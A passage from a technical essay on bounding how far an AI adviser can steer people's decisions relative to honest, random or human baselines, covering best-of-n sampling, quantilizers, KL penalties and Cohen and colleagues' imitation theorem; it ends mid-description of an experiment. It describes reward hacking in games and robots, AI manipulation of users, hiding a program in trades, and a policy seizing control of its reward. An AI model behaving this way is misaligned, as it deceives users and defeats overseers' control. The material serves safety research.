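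Comparing the adviser with a fixed text avoids this problem. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. Some participants talked to the AI about a policy, an investment or a food supplement while it tried to steer them towards one option. Others read information cards that also favoured one option, so the comparison shows how persuasive the AI was relative to a one-sided text. In the health experiments, an AI with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, but this doesn't show that it steered people less than an honest answer would have.

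Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which are usually larger than steering factors. If an outcome's probability rises from 50% to 75%, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1. The odds ratio is 3, but the steering factor is 1.5.

### The prosecutor's report as a one-bit channel

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a judge and a prosecutor, every probability is known, so an honest baseline can be compared with the others. As before, 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and the prosecutor's best one-bit report leads to conviction 60% of the time.

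| Baseline | Probability of conviction | Steering factor of the best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | infinite |
| Honest report | 0.3 | 2 |
| Random verdict that the judge takes for the investigator's | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 relative to an honest report equals the counting limit for one bit only by coincidence. If the judge would convict at a 40% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could report "guilty" for more innocent defendants and win convictions 75% of the time. An honest report would still lead to conviction 30% of the time, so the factor would be 2.5.

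"Honest" here means that the report reveals who is guilty. In another sense the prosecutor is honest throughout, because the law requires a truthful report of whatever the investigation finds. The prosecutor influences the outcome by choosing an investigation that doesn't distinguish some innocent defendants from guilty ones. If the baseline were a truthful report of that same investigation, the factor would be 1.

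Someone worried about miscarriages of justice would instead choose E to be the conviction of an innocent defendant. Its probability is zero with honest reports and 0.3 under the prosecutor's scheme, so the factor against an honest baseline is infinite. The scheme looks like an improvement if the baseline is a random verdict, which would convict an innocent defendant 35% of the time.

### A limit that does not depend on length

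The prosecutor can't get more than 60% with a longer report. Let π be the prior probability of guilt and T the probability at which the judge convicts, with π below T. Suppose the judge updates rationally and knows how the prosecutor decides what to report. Then:

1. After any report that leads to conviction, the probability of guilt is at least T. This is true of every such report, so at least a fraction T of all convicted defendants are guilty.
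2. The probability that a defendant is both convicted and guilty is therefore at least T × probability of conviction.
3. That probability can't exceed π, the probability that the defendant is guilty.

So

probability of conviction ≤ π/T.

The probability of conviction is at most π/T, which is 0.6 when π = 0.3 and T = 0.5. This limit doesn't depend on the number of bits, so it is the same for a single word and a thousand-page report. An honest report leads to conviction with probability π, so the steering factor against an honest baseline is at most (π/T)/π = 1/T.

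The same applies to any receiver who takes a drastic step only when confident enough that some condition holds. If the condition holds one time in a million and the receiver acts only when at least 50% confident, no adviser can make the receiver act more than two times in a million, however long its answer is.

A stricter threshold also limits mistaken actions. At most a fraction 1 − T of actions are mistaken, so the probability of a mistaken action is at most π(1 − T)/T. For π = 0.3, this bound is 0.3 when T is 0.5 and 0.033 when T is 0.9.

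Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who is free to lie can't gain more than one who must report truthfully, so a prosecutor who can lie does no better against a judge who understands the situation. Their model excludes payments and anything else that changes what the receiver wants. But a real adviser might flatter or frighten people into acting on weaker evidence, which lowers T and raises the limit.

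### When the receiver does not know the reporting policy

The limit fails if the judge is wrong about how the prosecutor reports. Suppose the judge thinks every report is honest, and the prosecutor calls every defendant guilty. The judge then convicts every defendant instead of 60% of them, and the conviction rate is 3.3 times the honest baseline.

Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study a judge who learns the prosecutor's reporting policy from a record of past cases, each showing the report and the truth. The judge convicts after a "guilty" report if at least half of the past defendants with that report were guilty. With two past cases in the record, one guilty defendant is enough to meet this threshold. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the chance of at least one in the record is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Lying about innocent defendants doesn't reduce this chance, so the prosecutor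 does best by calling everyone guilty.

The judge then convicts 51% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. This is still below 60%, but the judge now convicts an innocent defendant in 36% of all cases, above the limit of 30%. The judge reaches the right verdict 49.6% of the time, compared with 70% for a judge who has no reports and always acquits.

A long record has the opposite effect. If the prosecutor reported "guilty" for 3/7 of the innocent, as in the 60% scheme, half of the defendants with that report would be guilty in the long run. In any finite record, the share would fall below half about as often as above it, and the judge would acquit when it fell below. To stay credible, the prosecutor lies somewhat less. Sood and Best prove that the judge can therefore do better with a limited record than with perfect knowledge of the policy. As the record grows, the conviction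 rate approaches 60%.

People need to find out which advice was wrong before they can learn an adviser's policy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that mostly argued for correct answers with some participants and for wrong answers with others. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

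Five conversations is a small number, and people might do better in fields they know well. But the participants who got no feedback were far from knowing the adviser's policy, so the limit of π/T would not have protected them. Advice on rare, high-stakes decisions also often comes with little feedback.

### What a limit on messages adds

When the adviser has a single target and the receiver is rational, the number of messages hardly matters, since one bit is enough to reach π/T. The number matters when the adviser would be satisfied with any of several outcomes. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) works out how much it matters in a model where the receiver has a safe default and takes a particular risky action only if sufficiently sure that it is the right one.

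Suppose each of eight new suppliers is equally likely to be the best. The office keeps its current supplier unless it is at least 80% sure that a particular new firm is the best. If the office knows the adviser's policy, their formula gives these limits:

| Length of answer | Messages | Highest probability that the office switches to any new firm | Highest probability that it switches to H |
|---|---|---|---|
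| 1 bit | 2 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 0.469 | 0.156 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1 | 0.156 |

For H alone, the limit is π/T = 0.125/0.8 = 0.156 at every answer length. An adviser with one bit can use one message to recommend H but needs the other to recommend nobody. With two bits it can recommend three firms, which triples the chance of a switch. With three bits it can name the best firm every time, so the office always switches.

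Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit that applies to any rational receiver and any aim. If an adviser has M ≥ 2 messages, adding one more can raise the highest achievable probability of E by at most a fraction 2/(M − 1) of its current value. The proof starts with the best scheme for M + 1 messages and merges the two messages that contribute least to the probability of E. Together these contribute at most 2/(M + 1) of the total, so merging them loses at most that much. M messages can therefore achieve at least (M − 1)/(M + 1) of the probability that M + 1 messages can.

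Under this limit, adding a third message can at most triple the probability, and adding a ninth can raise it by at most 29%. Going from one bit to three can multiply it by at most 28. These figures compare the adviser with one that has fewer messages and uses them as well as possible, so they don't limit steering relative to an honest answer.

### Benefit to the receiver

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask whether a person gains anything from a rational exchange with an AI that has its own aims. In their model, the truth is a string of n bits, each representing a fact that the AI can see and the person has to guess. The person wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible, while the AI wants the person to guess "1" as often as possible. The AI's message can be of any length.

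They prove that if the AI chooses the scheme that is best for itself, the person gets at most 3/2 times as many bits right, on average, as by relying on prior beliefs alone. The proof has three steps:

1. On each bit, give the person one point for a correct guess and the AI one point for a guess of "1". The two can both score only if the bit really is 1. Their combined score is therefore at most n plus the number of 1s in the truth, and a higher score for the AI leaves less room for the person's.
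2. The AI always has a fairly good scheme available. It draws a decoy string from the prior and tells the person that the truth is either the real string or the decoy, without saying which. The person is then willing to guess "1" wherever either string has a 1.
3. The AI's best scheme must score at least as well as this one. Combined with the first step, this means that the AI's answer removes at most half of the errors the person would have made alone. Prior beliefs already get at least half the bits right, so the improvement is at most a factor of 3/2.

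If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit as a separate prosecutor's case, in which the judge is right 70% of the time with or without the report. If the bits are correlated, the person can still benefit. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which the average number of correct guesses rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 1.26. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

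These ratios measure benefit to the receiver, not steering. The prosecutor's report has a benefit ratio of 1, but its steering factor is 2 against an honest report and infinite against no report. The reverse happens in the six-bit example. With no message, the person has no reason to prefer either value for five of the bits, so they guess "1" on all five if ties go the AI's way. The AI's best scheme also produces five guesses of "1" on average, but the person gets 26% more bits right.

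## A typical human answer as the baseline

A human baseline gives each message m the probability Q(m) that a person from a stated group would send it in answer to the same question. The group could be the purchasing staff of one company, licensed physicians, or the users of a particular website. An analyst needs to know what these people say but, unlike with an honest answer as the baseline, does not need to know the truth.

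In the supplier example, human advisers name H 2% of the time, the baseline risk is 0.0356, and an adviser that always names H has a steering factor of 22.5. Naming a supplier takes 3 bits, so the counting limit is 8, which the steering factor exceeds. The general form of the bound gives a limit of 1/Q(m) for an adviser that always sends m, which is 1/0.02 = 50 for H. In bits, this limit is log2 50 = 5.6, and it depends on how improbable the answer is among human advisers, not on its length. If half of all human advisers would send the same 40-word reply, an AI that always sends it adds at most one bit of steering.

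### Sixteen drafts of a 500-word answer

Few long texts are common, though. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, so at roughly 1 bit per character, the rate for printed English given earlier, a typical answer has a probability of about 2^−3,000, even if an ordinary person wrote it. An adviser that always sends one such text could make some outcome about 2^3,000 times as likely as human advisers do. The bound depends on the ratio P(m)/Q(m), and with long texts an adviser can keep this ratio small only by varying its answers much as people do. If it sends each text about as often as people do, its steering factor is near 1.

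A simple way to arrange this is to have people write 16 drafts without the adviser's involvement. The adviser then picks one but can't edit it, and the office sees only that draft.

The chosen draft can't carry more risk than all 16 drafts added together. Each draft, taken alone, is a typical human answer, so on average it carries the baseline risk. Therefore

probability of E with the chosen draft ≤ 16 × baseline risk.

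With n drafts the factor is n. This holds even if the adviser is malicious and knows exactly which draft the office will find persuasive. It also holds if the drafts resemble one another, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent.

The counting bound applies here too. The adviser's message is a number from 1 to 16, which takes 4 bits, and choosing the number at random would give the office a typical human draft. The office receives 500 words, but the adviser contributed only 4 bits to them.

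In the supplier example, the probability that at least one of 16 independent human drafts names H is 1 − 0.98^16 = 27.6%. An adviser that picks such a draft whenever one exists gets H the contract 23.5% of the time, for a steering factor of 6.6. If the adviser could write its own answer, H would win 80% of the time.

### How many drafts to use

AI developers call this method best-of-n sampling. They usually draw the drafts from a language model and let a second model score them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each answer. Let F(m) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than m, and let F⁻(m) be the probability that it scores lower. If no two answers have the same score, the best of n drafts is m with probability

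F(m)^n − F⁻(m)^n ≤ n × (F(m) − F⁻(m)) = n × Q(m).

The inequality holds because a^n − b^n equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1 when a and b are probabilities. The worst-case ratio is therefore at most n, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also proves.

Beirami and colleagues add two limits. The KL divergence from the baseline is at most log n − (n − 1)/n in natural logarithms, a formula that earlier papers had treated as the exact value. The win rate, the chance that the chosen draft outscores a fresh one, is at most n/(n + 1), because the fresh draft is as likely as any of the other n to be the best of all n + 1.

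| Drafts | Limit on the steering factor | In bits | Limit on KL divergence, in bits | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 6.6 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 8.6 | 99.9% |

Going from 16 drafts to 1,024 raises the win rate by at most six percentage points but multiplies the limit on risk by 64. This is not worthwhile if most drafts are adequate and the user just wants a better one, but it may be for a hard problem that only one draft in a thousand solves.

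More drafts can also make the chosen answer worse. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a scorer that is usually right about which of two typical drafts is better. They prove that best-of-n gets the best achievable win rate if n is well chosen. If n is too large, the top-scoring draft is more likely to be one that the scorer overrates.

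### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed an AI design with the same kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented in 2016. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Take a base distribution Q over actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to achieve a stated goal.
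3. Go down the ranking from the top until the probabilities of the actions add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
4. Pick one of these actions at random, with the probability counted in step 3 divided by q.

An action above the cut-off has probability Q(a)/q, an action at the cut-off has at most that, and an action below it has none. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

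expected harm = sum of P(a) × c(a)

≤ (1/q) × (sum of Q(a) × c(a)).

The last sum is the expected harm from someone who acts according to the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. The designers don't have to specify the harm, because the inequality holds for every c.

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lower cancer rates. It could do so by making people die of something else first, and that plan might score highly under a badly specified goal. Doctors almost never propose such plans, so a quantilizer based on what doctors do would rarely choose one.

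Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more of the goal. The argument has two parts:

1. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee fails for at least one kind of harm, namely harm that only this action causes. A strategy with the guarantee must therefore keep every action's probability at or below Q(a)/q.
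2. Under that cap, the way to score highest is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer.

With 100 equally common actions and q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random among the best ten. Always picking the best action would score higher, but that action would be 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it were the only harmful one, the expected harm would also be 100 times as high.

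A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, because developers already train chatbots to stay close to a base model. The result applies when the designers know that the base distribution is fairly safe and know nothing else about the harm.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests building an approximate quantilizer by taking the best of n drafts sampled from a model of human behaviour. The approximation is rough, because a quantilizer with q = 1/16 always picks from the top sixteenth, while the best of 16 drafts falls there only 64% of the time. For both, the expected harm is at most 16 times that of a single draft. Each extra bit doubles the number of drafts needed, so 20 bits take about a million.

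Jermyn doubts that quantilizing is worth the added risk, because whatever makes the system more powerful than the human model also makes it more dangerous. One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no human model. The two views use different baselines. Selecting among 16 drafts may multiply the risk by 16 compared with plain imitation, but compared with an adviser that can write anything, it replaces a factor of up to 2^3,000 with one of 16.

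### The coffee-making robot

In the coffee-making example from the LessWrong discussion, people operate a robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A perfect imitator of these operators would succeed just as often. A 25% quantilizer picks from the best quarter of their attempts, so it would succeed every time if it ranked attempts correctly.

The commenter who gave the example called this technically equivalent to a human imitator plus an AI that can output only 2 bits. The 2 bits set the imitator's random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. An AI that picks the best of four random seeds gets coffee 1 − (1/2)^4 = 94% of the time. With either design, an accident is at most four times as likely as with a human operator.

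A 25% quantilizer applied to random motor commands almost never achieves anything, because almost all of the best quarter are useless too. If one random sequence in a trillion makes coffee, the quantilizer succeeds four times in a trillion. To succeed every time, it would need a q of one in a trillion, or about 40 bits, and the guarantee would then only limit an accident to being at most a trillion times as likely as under random commands.

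In this example, going from random commands to reliable coffee takes 40 bits of selection. The human operators supply 39 of them, and the AI has to add only one.

### Carey's theorems

Ryan Carey examined when quantilizing beats plain imitation and plain optimization. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into a stated reward, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden part, which they left out. The human demonstrations are good enough that the hidden part averages at least −k. Which strategy has the best guaranteed performance depends on how large the hidden part can be:

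| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| limited | unlimited | quantilizing |
| unlimited | limited | imitating or optimizing, depending on k and the limit |
| unlimited | unlimited | imitating |

Taylor's setting belongs in the first row, with no hidden gains. The average hidden loss is then at most k for an imitator and k/q for a quantilizer. Quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the average stated reward by more than k × (1/q − 1). For q = 1/16, the best sixteenth of actions would have to beat the average by more than 15k. Carey notes in the post *When to use quantilization* that imitation is therefore the better choice for many goals.

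The guarantee fails in the third row because gains and losses can cancel. If half of all human decisions have an unforeseen gain of $1 million and the other half have an unforeseen loss of $1 million, the average hidden loss is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the losing half and lose $1 million every time. MIRI's summary lists this as a weakness of quantilizers.

The bound on the steering factor still holds, because probabilities can't be negative and so can't cancel. But if E is "the decision costs $1 million", the baseline risk is 0.5. Twice that is 1, so the limit allows E to happen every time.

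### Experiments with games and robots

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed stated rewards:

- In a driving game, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the stated reward was for being far to the right. An AI trained only on this reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In a game with a hopping robot, the true goal was to stay up and move forward, and the stated reward was for leaning forward at the ankle. The AI leaned forward and fell over.
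- In a pinball game, the AI trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The true score subtracted a penalty for this.

Carey trained neural networks to imitate either all of the recorded human play or, for the quantilizers, only the part with the highest stated reward. The quantilizers did better than the reward-trained AI in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger q improved little on it. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

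Pinball was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied, because the penalty could never be positive. The poor result there doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the damage from selection but doesn't promise an improvement. The trained networks also only approximated a quantilizer. The experiments were small, with five training runs per setting, and AI systems have changed a great deal since 2019.

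In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n with a robot-control model's own behaviour as the baseline. Their simulated robot had to move objects without hitting obstacles or people's hands. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a checker predicted their results and picked one. With a single proposal, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of episodes. With 75 proposals, this fell to 4.5% when the checker was accurate, but only to 9.1% when the researchers had built errors into it.

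On some tasks the faulty checkers did real damage. In a task with a banana, the share of episodes with violations rose from 40% with 5 proposals to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten episodes.

They also had a checker reject every movement that it predicted to be unsafe. On the same set of decisions, it let an unsafe movement through 95 times with 5 proposals per decision and 161 times with 75. Having 15 times as many proposals could have multiplied the number of unsafe decisions by up to 15, because the best of 75 proposals is always the best of some group of five. The number actually grew by a factor of 1.7. The checker was mistaken rather than malicious, so it did not tend to favor the worst movements.

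### Harm from ordinary human advice

People sometimes give harmful advice, and the adviser can multiply that risk too. If typical human answers lead to E in 1% of cases, an adviser choosing among 16 of them could raise that to as much as 16%. If typical answers lead to E in more than 6.25% (1/16) of cases, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

Medical advice may well be in that range. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), specialists rated possible responses to questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, while following an AI system's recommendations could have done so in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. Even if physicians' own answers carried only a 2.9% risk, the limit for the best of 16 would be 46%.

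The 46% figure assumes an adviser trying to cause severe harm. A competent and well-meaning adviser would usually lower the risk, as the accurate checker did for the robot. The limit is most useful for outcomes that human advice almost never causes. If human advisers cause some disaster once in a million answers, choosing among 16 such answers causes it at most 16 times in a million.

A reviewer could also remove suspicious drafts before the adviser chooses. If the reviewer rejects 10% of all drafts, each remaining answer becomes at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely as before. Even if the reviewer always rejected the wrong drafts, the limit would rise only from 16 to about 17.8.

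Records of ordinary work can supply the evidence about human risk. To certify a risk of at most 1% when an AI picks one of 16 drafts, an analyst has to show that the human risk is at most 1 in 1,600. By the rule of three, 4,800 past answers are enough if E never occurred. A 10-bit answer with random messages as the baseline would need 307,200 trials. The human evidence applies only if the past cases resemble the new ones and the office treats a draft picked by an AI the same way it treated the earlier human advice.

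### Repeated answers

The factor of 16 applies to one choice. After ten choices, the adviser has sent 40 bits, and a particular sequence of ten answers may be up to 16^10, or about a trillion, times as likely as it would be with human advisers. This larger factor is the limit when the harm requires a certain combination of answers. If each answer separately risks one bad purchase, the expected number of bad purchases is still at most 16 times the human figure.

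An extreme example is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as the baseline. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin flip, so each looks harmless on its own. But another computer might record the trades as 0s and 1s and run the result as a program. A million trades could then encode a dangerous program that coin flips would essentially never produce.

Khattar and colleagues' robot could make up to 40 choices per episode, each from 75 proposals. The bound for a whole episode is therefore a factor of about 10^75, which is far too large to explain the modest increases in their experiment.

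Designers can restore the factor of 16 by having the adviser choose once among 16 complete sets of ten answers. But people would then have to write the later answers before they knew what had followed from the earlier ones.

### Which people to compare with

The steering factor depends heavily on which human advisers are used as the baseline. If they are H's own salespeople and name H 90% of the time, the baseline risk is 0.722 and an AI that always names H has a steering factor of only 1.1. An analyst can expose this biased choice of advisers by reporting the baseline risk along with the factor. Sixteen times 0.722 is far above 1, so a certificate based on these salespeople would rule out nothing.

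If the baseline is a group of experts who make up 1% of people, an answer can be up to 100 times as common among them as among people in general. The best of 16 expert drafts then has a limit of 16 relative to experts but 1,600 relative to everyone. Jermyn imagines asking a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person and points out that such a person could be a biologist whose useful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Expert advice can do more good and more harm than typical advice, so the analyst needs the experts' own record, not the general public's.

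The human baseline also depends on the tools people use. In Wu and colleagues' randomized study, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues also report that 66% of American physicians now use language models. A survey of physicians' typical advice will therefore partly reflect AI advice. If the AI under test has already persuaded most physicians to recommend a drug, its recommendation of that drug will look ordinary, with a steering factor near 1. Collecting the human answers before the AI comes into use avoids this, but that baseline becomes outdated as medicine changes.

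### Answers that nobody would give

If no one in the group would ever give the answer m, Q(m) is zero and the bound is infinite. Carey proves the corresponding result for hidden losses. If a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, its possible loss is unlimited, because the demonstrations contain no information about that action.

This affects some methods that seem cautious, such as having an AI maximise a weighted sum of the stated reward and how human-like the action is. Such an AI generally settles on a single best action. If there are very many possible actions, as with 500-word texts, even a human-like one has a tiny probability under the base distribution, so Carey's argument allows an enormous loss. Selecting from actual drafts avoids the problem, since the adviser can't send anything a person didn't write.

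The drawback of this baseline is that the adviser can't send a brilliant answer that no person would have thought of. A 4-bit choice among 16 human drafts can make a one-in-16 insight frequent, but a one-in-a-billion insight will still be very rare. Jermyn similarly argues that a model of an ordinary good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

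Some answers are new only in their wording. People may never have written a given paragraph in favour of firm H, even though 2% of advisers recommend H. If the office receives only the firm's name, the analyst can use the 2% probability of the recommendation instead of the probability of the text.

### One predictable person

A baseline can also be too narrow. A model that predicts one person's answers very accurately may assign almost all the probability to a single answer, X. If each draft has a 99.9% chance of being X, there is only a 1.6% chance that at least one of 16 drafts differs. The adviser is then about as safe as the person it imitates, but hardly more useful.

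One remedy is to vary the person's circumstances slightly. The model could predict what the person would choose if the options came in a different order, if the room were a little warmer, or if they had just thought of a random word. People often miss a good plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they considered and rejected it, so these changes could bring out reasonable alternatives. The changes can also make an answer worse, for example if someone decides whether to wear a jacket based on an imaginary temperature.

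Another remedy is to ask many people, whose answers will vary more than one person's would. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who gives terrible advice. Suppose one person in 1,000 would recommend a disastrous plan and the others never would. Drafts from a model of one of the other 999 would never include a disastrous plan, but a malicious adviser choosing among 16 drafts from the whole group would find one 1.6% of the time.

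## When the human baseline is a learned model

Analysts seldom know how often people would give each possible answer, especially when the answers are long texts, so they use a language model trained on human writing as the baseline. AI developers usually measure closeness to that model by KL divergence, the average of the log ratio, instead of by the worst-case ratio W. One common training method rewards an AI for its answers and penalizes it for KL divergence from the model it started as. Using a model and using KL divergence weaken the guarantee for different reasons, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

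### KL divergence limits only an average

Suppose people give answers that are certain to cause E once in a million times. If W is at most 2, which is one bit, an adviser brings about E at most two times in a million. A KL budget of one bit allows far more. Let b be the baseline risk and p the probability of E with the adviser. By the data processing inequality, the adviser's KL divergence from the baseline is at least

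p × log2(p/b) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

For b = 0.000001 and p = 0.068, the first term is 0.068 × log2(68,000) = 1.09 and the second is 0.932 × log2(0.932) = −0.09, so the total is 1 bit. An adviser with a 1-bit budget can therefore cause E in about 6.8% of cases, 68,000 times as often as people do, by sending the dangerous answers 6.8% of the time and otherwise answering as people would. A ratio of 68,000 is about 16 bits, but those bits have a weight of only 6.8% in the average.

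Between these two measures is the chi-squared divergence, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses. It averages the ratio itself, minus one, instead of the logarithm. All three measures agree about an adviser that picks at random from half of the baseline's answers, because each of those answers becomes exactly twice as likely. They disagree widely about the worst that an adviser could do:

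| Limit on the adviser | Highest risk if people cause E once in a million times | Highest risk if people cause E once in a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio of 2 | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| Average ratio of 2 (chi-squared divergence of 1) | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| KL divergence of 1 bit | 6.8% | 4.2% |

With a KL budget, making the human baseline a thousand times safer barely lowers the bound on the risk. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL budget guarantees a small chance of cheating if both the budget and the original model's chance of cheating are small. But the budget has to be very small, because even a hundredth of a bit lets an adviser raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.11%.

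Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this for rewards with a heavy-tailed distribution, where enormous values are rare but not exponentially rare. An AI can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the baseline is arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by getting an enormous reward in a tiny share of cases and copying the baseline in the rest. The reward models they tested mostly appeared to be light-tailed, so this result may not apply to them. But their data include an example of the gap between average and worst case, a high-reward text to which a language model gave a probability of about 10^−582. Sending it 1% of the time would produce only 19 bits of KL divergence, although the text would become about 10^580 times as likely.

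A penalty can give more protection than a budget if rewards have an upper limit. Suppose an AI maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline Q, measured in natural logarithms. Its best policy gives each answer m the probability Q(m) × e^(reward/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under Q. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

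*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies the same formula to an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Every accepted answer to a question becomes more likely by the same factor, so cheating answers make up the same share of accepted answers as before. If the checker accepts half of the original model's answers, the factor is at most 2. In a real network, however, training on one question also changes the answers to others, which can suppress or amplify cheating.

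### A model can be close to people while the AI is not

Even a perfect limit on divergence from a learned model of people might not limit divergence from people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

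Their example amounts to three coins. The first represents trusted people and never lands heads. The second and third represent the model and the AI, and each lands heads 0.5% of the time. The AI's divergence from the model is zero, and the people's divergence from the model is 0.007 bits. But the AI's divergence from the people is infinite, because its coin sometimes lands heads and theirs never does.

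Training a model to predict people makes the people's divergence from the model small, which is the wrong direction for safety. The training loss is high if people do something to which the model gave almost no probability, but it barely rises if the model gives some probability to things people never do. Suppose no human adviser would ever name firm H, but the model gives H a probability of 1 in 1,000. This adds about 0.0014 bits to the loss per answer. An AI that always names H is then 10 bits from the model and infinitely far from people. The worst-case ratio fails in the same way, since it is 1,000 relative to the model and infinite relative to people.

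### Cohen and colleagues' theorem

Cohen and colleagues show that this problem persists even when the model is ideal. Their imitator starts with every computer program that could generate human actions and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. It then raises the weights of programs that predicted trusted people's actions well, lowers the others, and uses the weighted average as its prediction.

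Theorem 1 concerns a situation in which some event has just happened for the first time. Take any goal, expressed as a score for how things turn out, and any target below the best achievable average score. Then there is a policy that beats the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator, from then until the end of the period being scored, is less than

d + K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) bits.

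K(goal) is the length of the shortest program that computes the score, and K(event) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. K(target) is the length of the shortest program for the number the policy uses to determine when to stop searching for better plans. That number is the target times the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search.

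Call the whole sum D. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and write a modified version, which acts identically until the event happens and then follows the high-scoring policy.
2. The modification adds at most D bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^−D times the weight of the original.
3. Before the event, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of human data from that period can change the ratio of their weights.
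4. This is true of every program, so when the event happens, at least 2^−D of the total weight is on programs that now follow the high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−D times the probability that this policy gives it.

The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most D bits however long it runs, because only the switch adds to the divergence. The AI can also imitate people while it waits for a suitable event, without using up any of the divergence it is allowed. Step 4 applies to each course of action separately, so the worst-case ratio relative to the imitator is also at most 2^D. Replacing KL divergence with the worst-case ratio would therefore not close this gap.

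The bound has no term for how people behave or how much human data the imitator has. More data helps only because some simple events have already happened, and there are always others still to come. For example, step number one trillion is easy to describe and happens only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

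Whether the high-scoring policy is dangerous depends on the goal. Cohen and colleagues consider a flawed goal for which a policy can get a near-perfect score only by taking control of the reward away from people. The theorem implies that such a policy fits within a modest budget, but training might not find it. No computer could run the ideal imitator, so the theorem applies to real language models only by analogy.

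Total variation distance would be a worse measure to limit here. The only actions that would become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed goal, even if the model of people is perfect.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. Mixtral played a student, and an AI in training played a teacher. After each of the student's replies, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The baseline was what Mixtral would have written as the teacher.

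Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per conversation. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the AI found a high-scoring strategy, the rewards far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the AI from learning anything, so they built the budget into the network.

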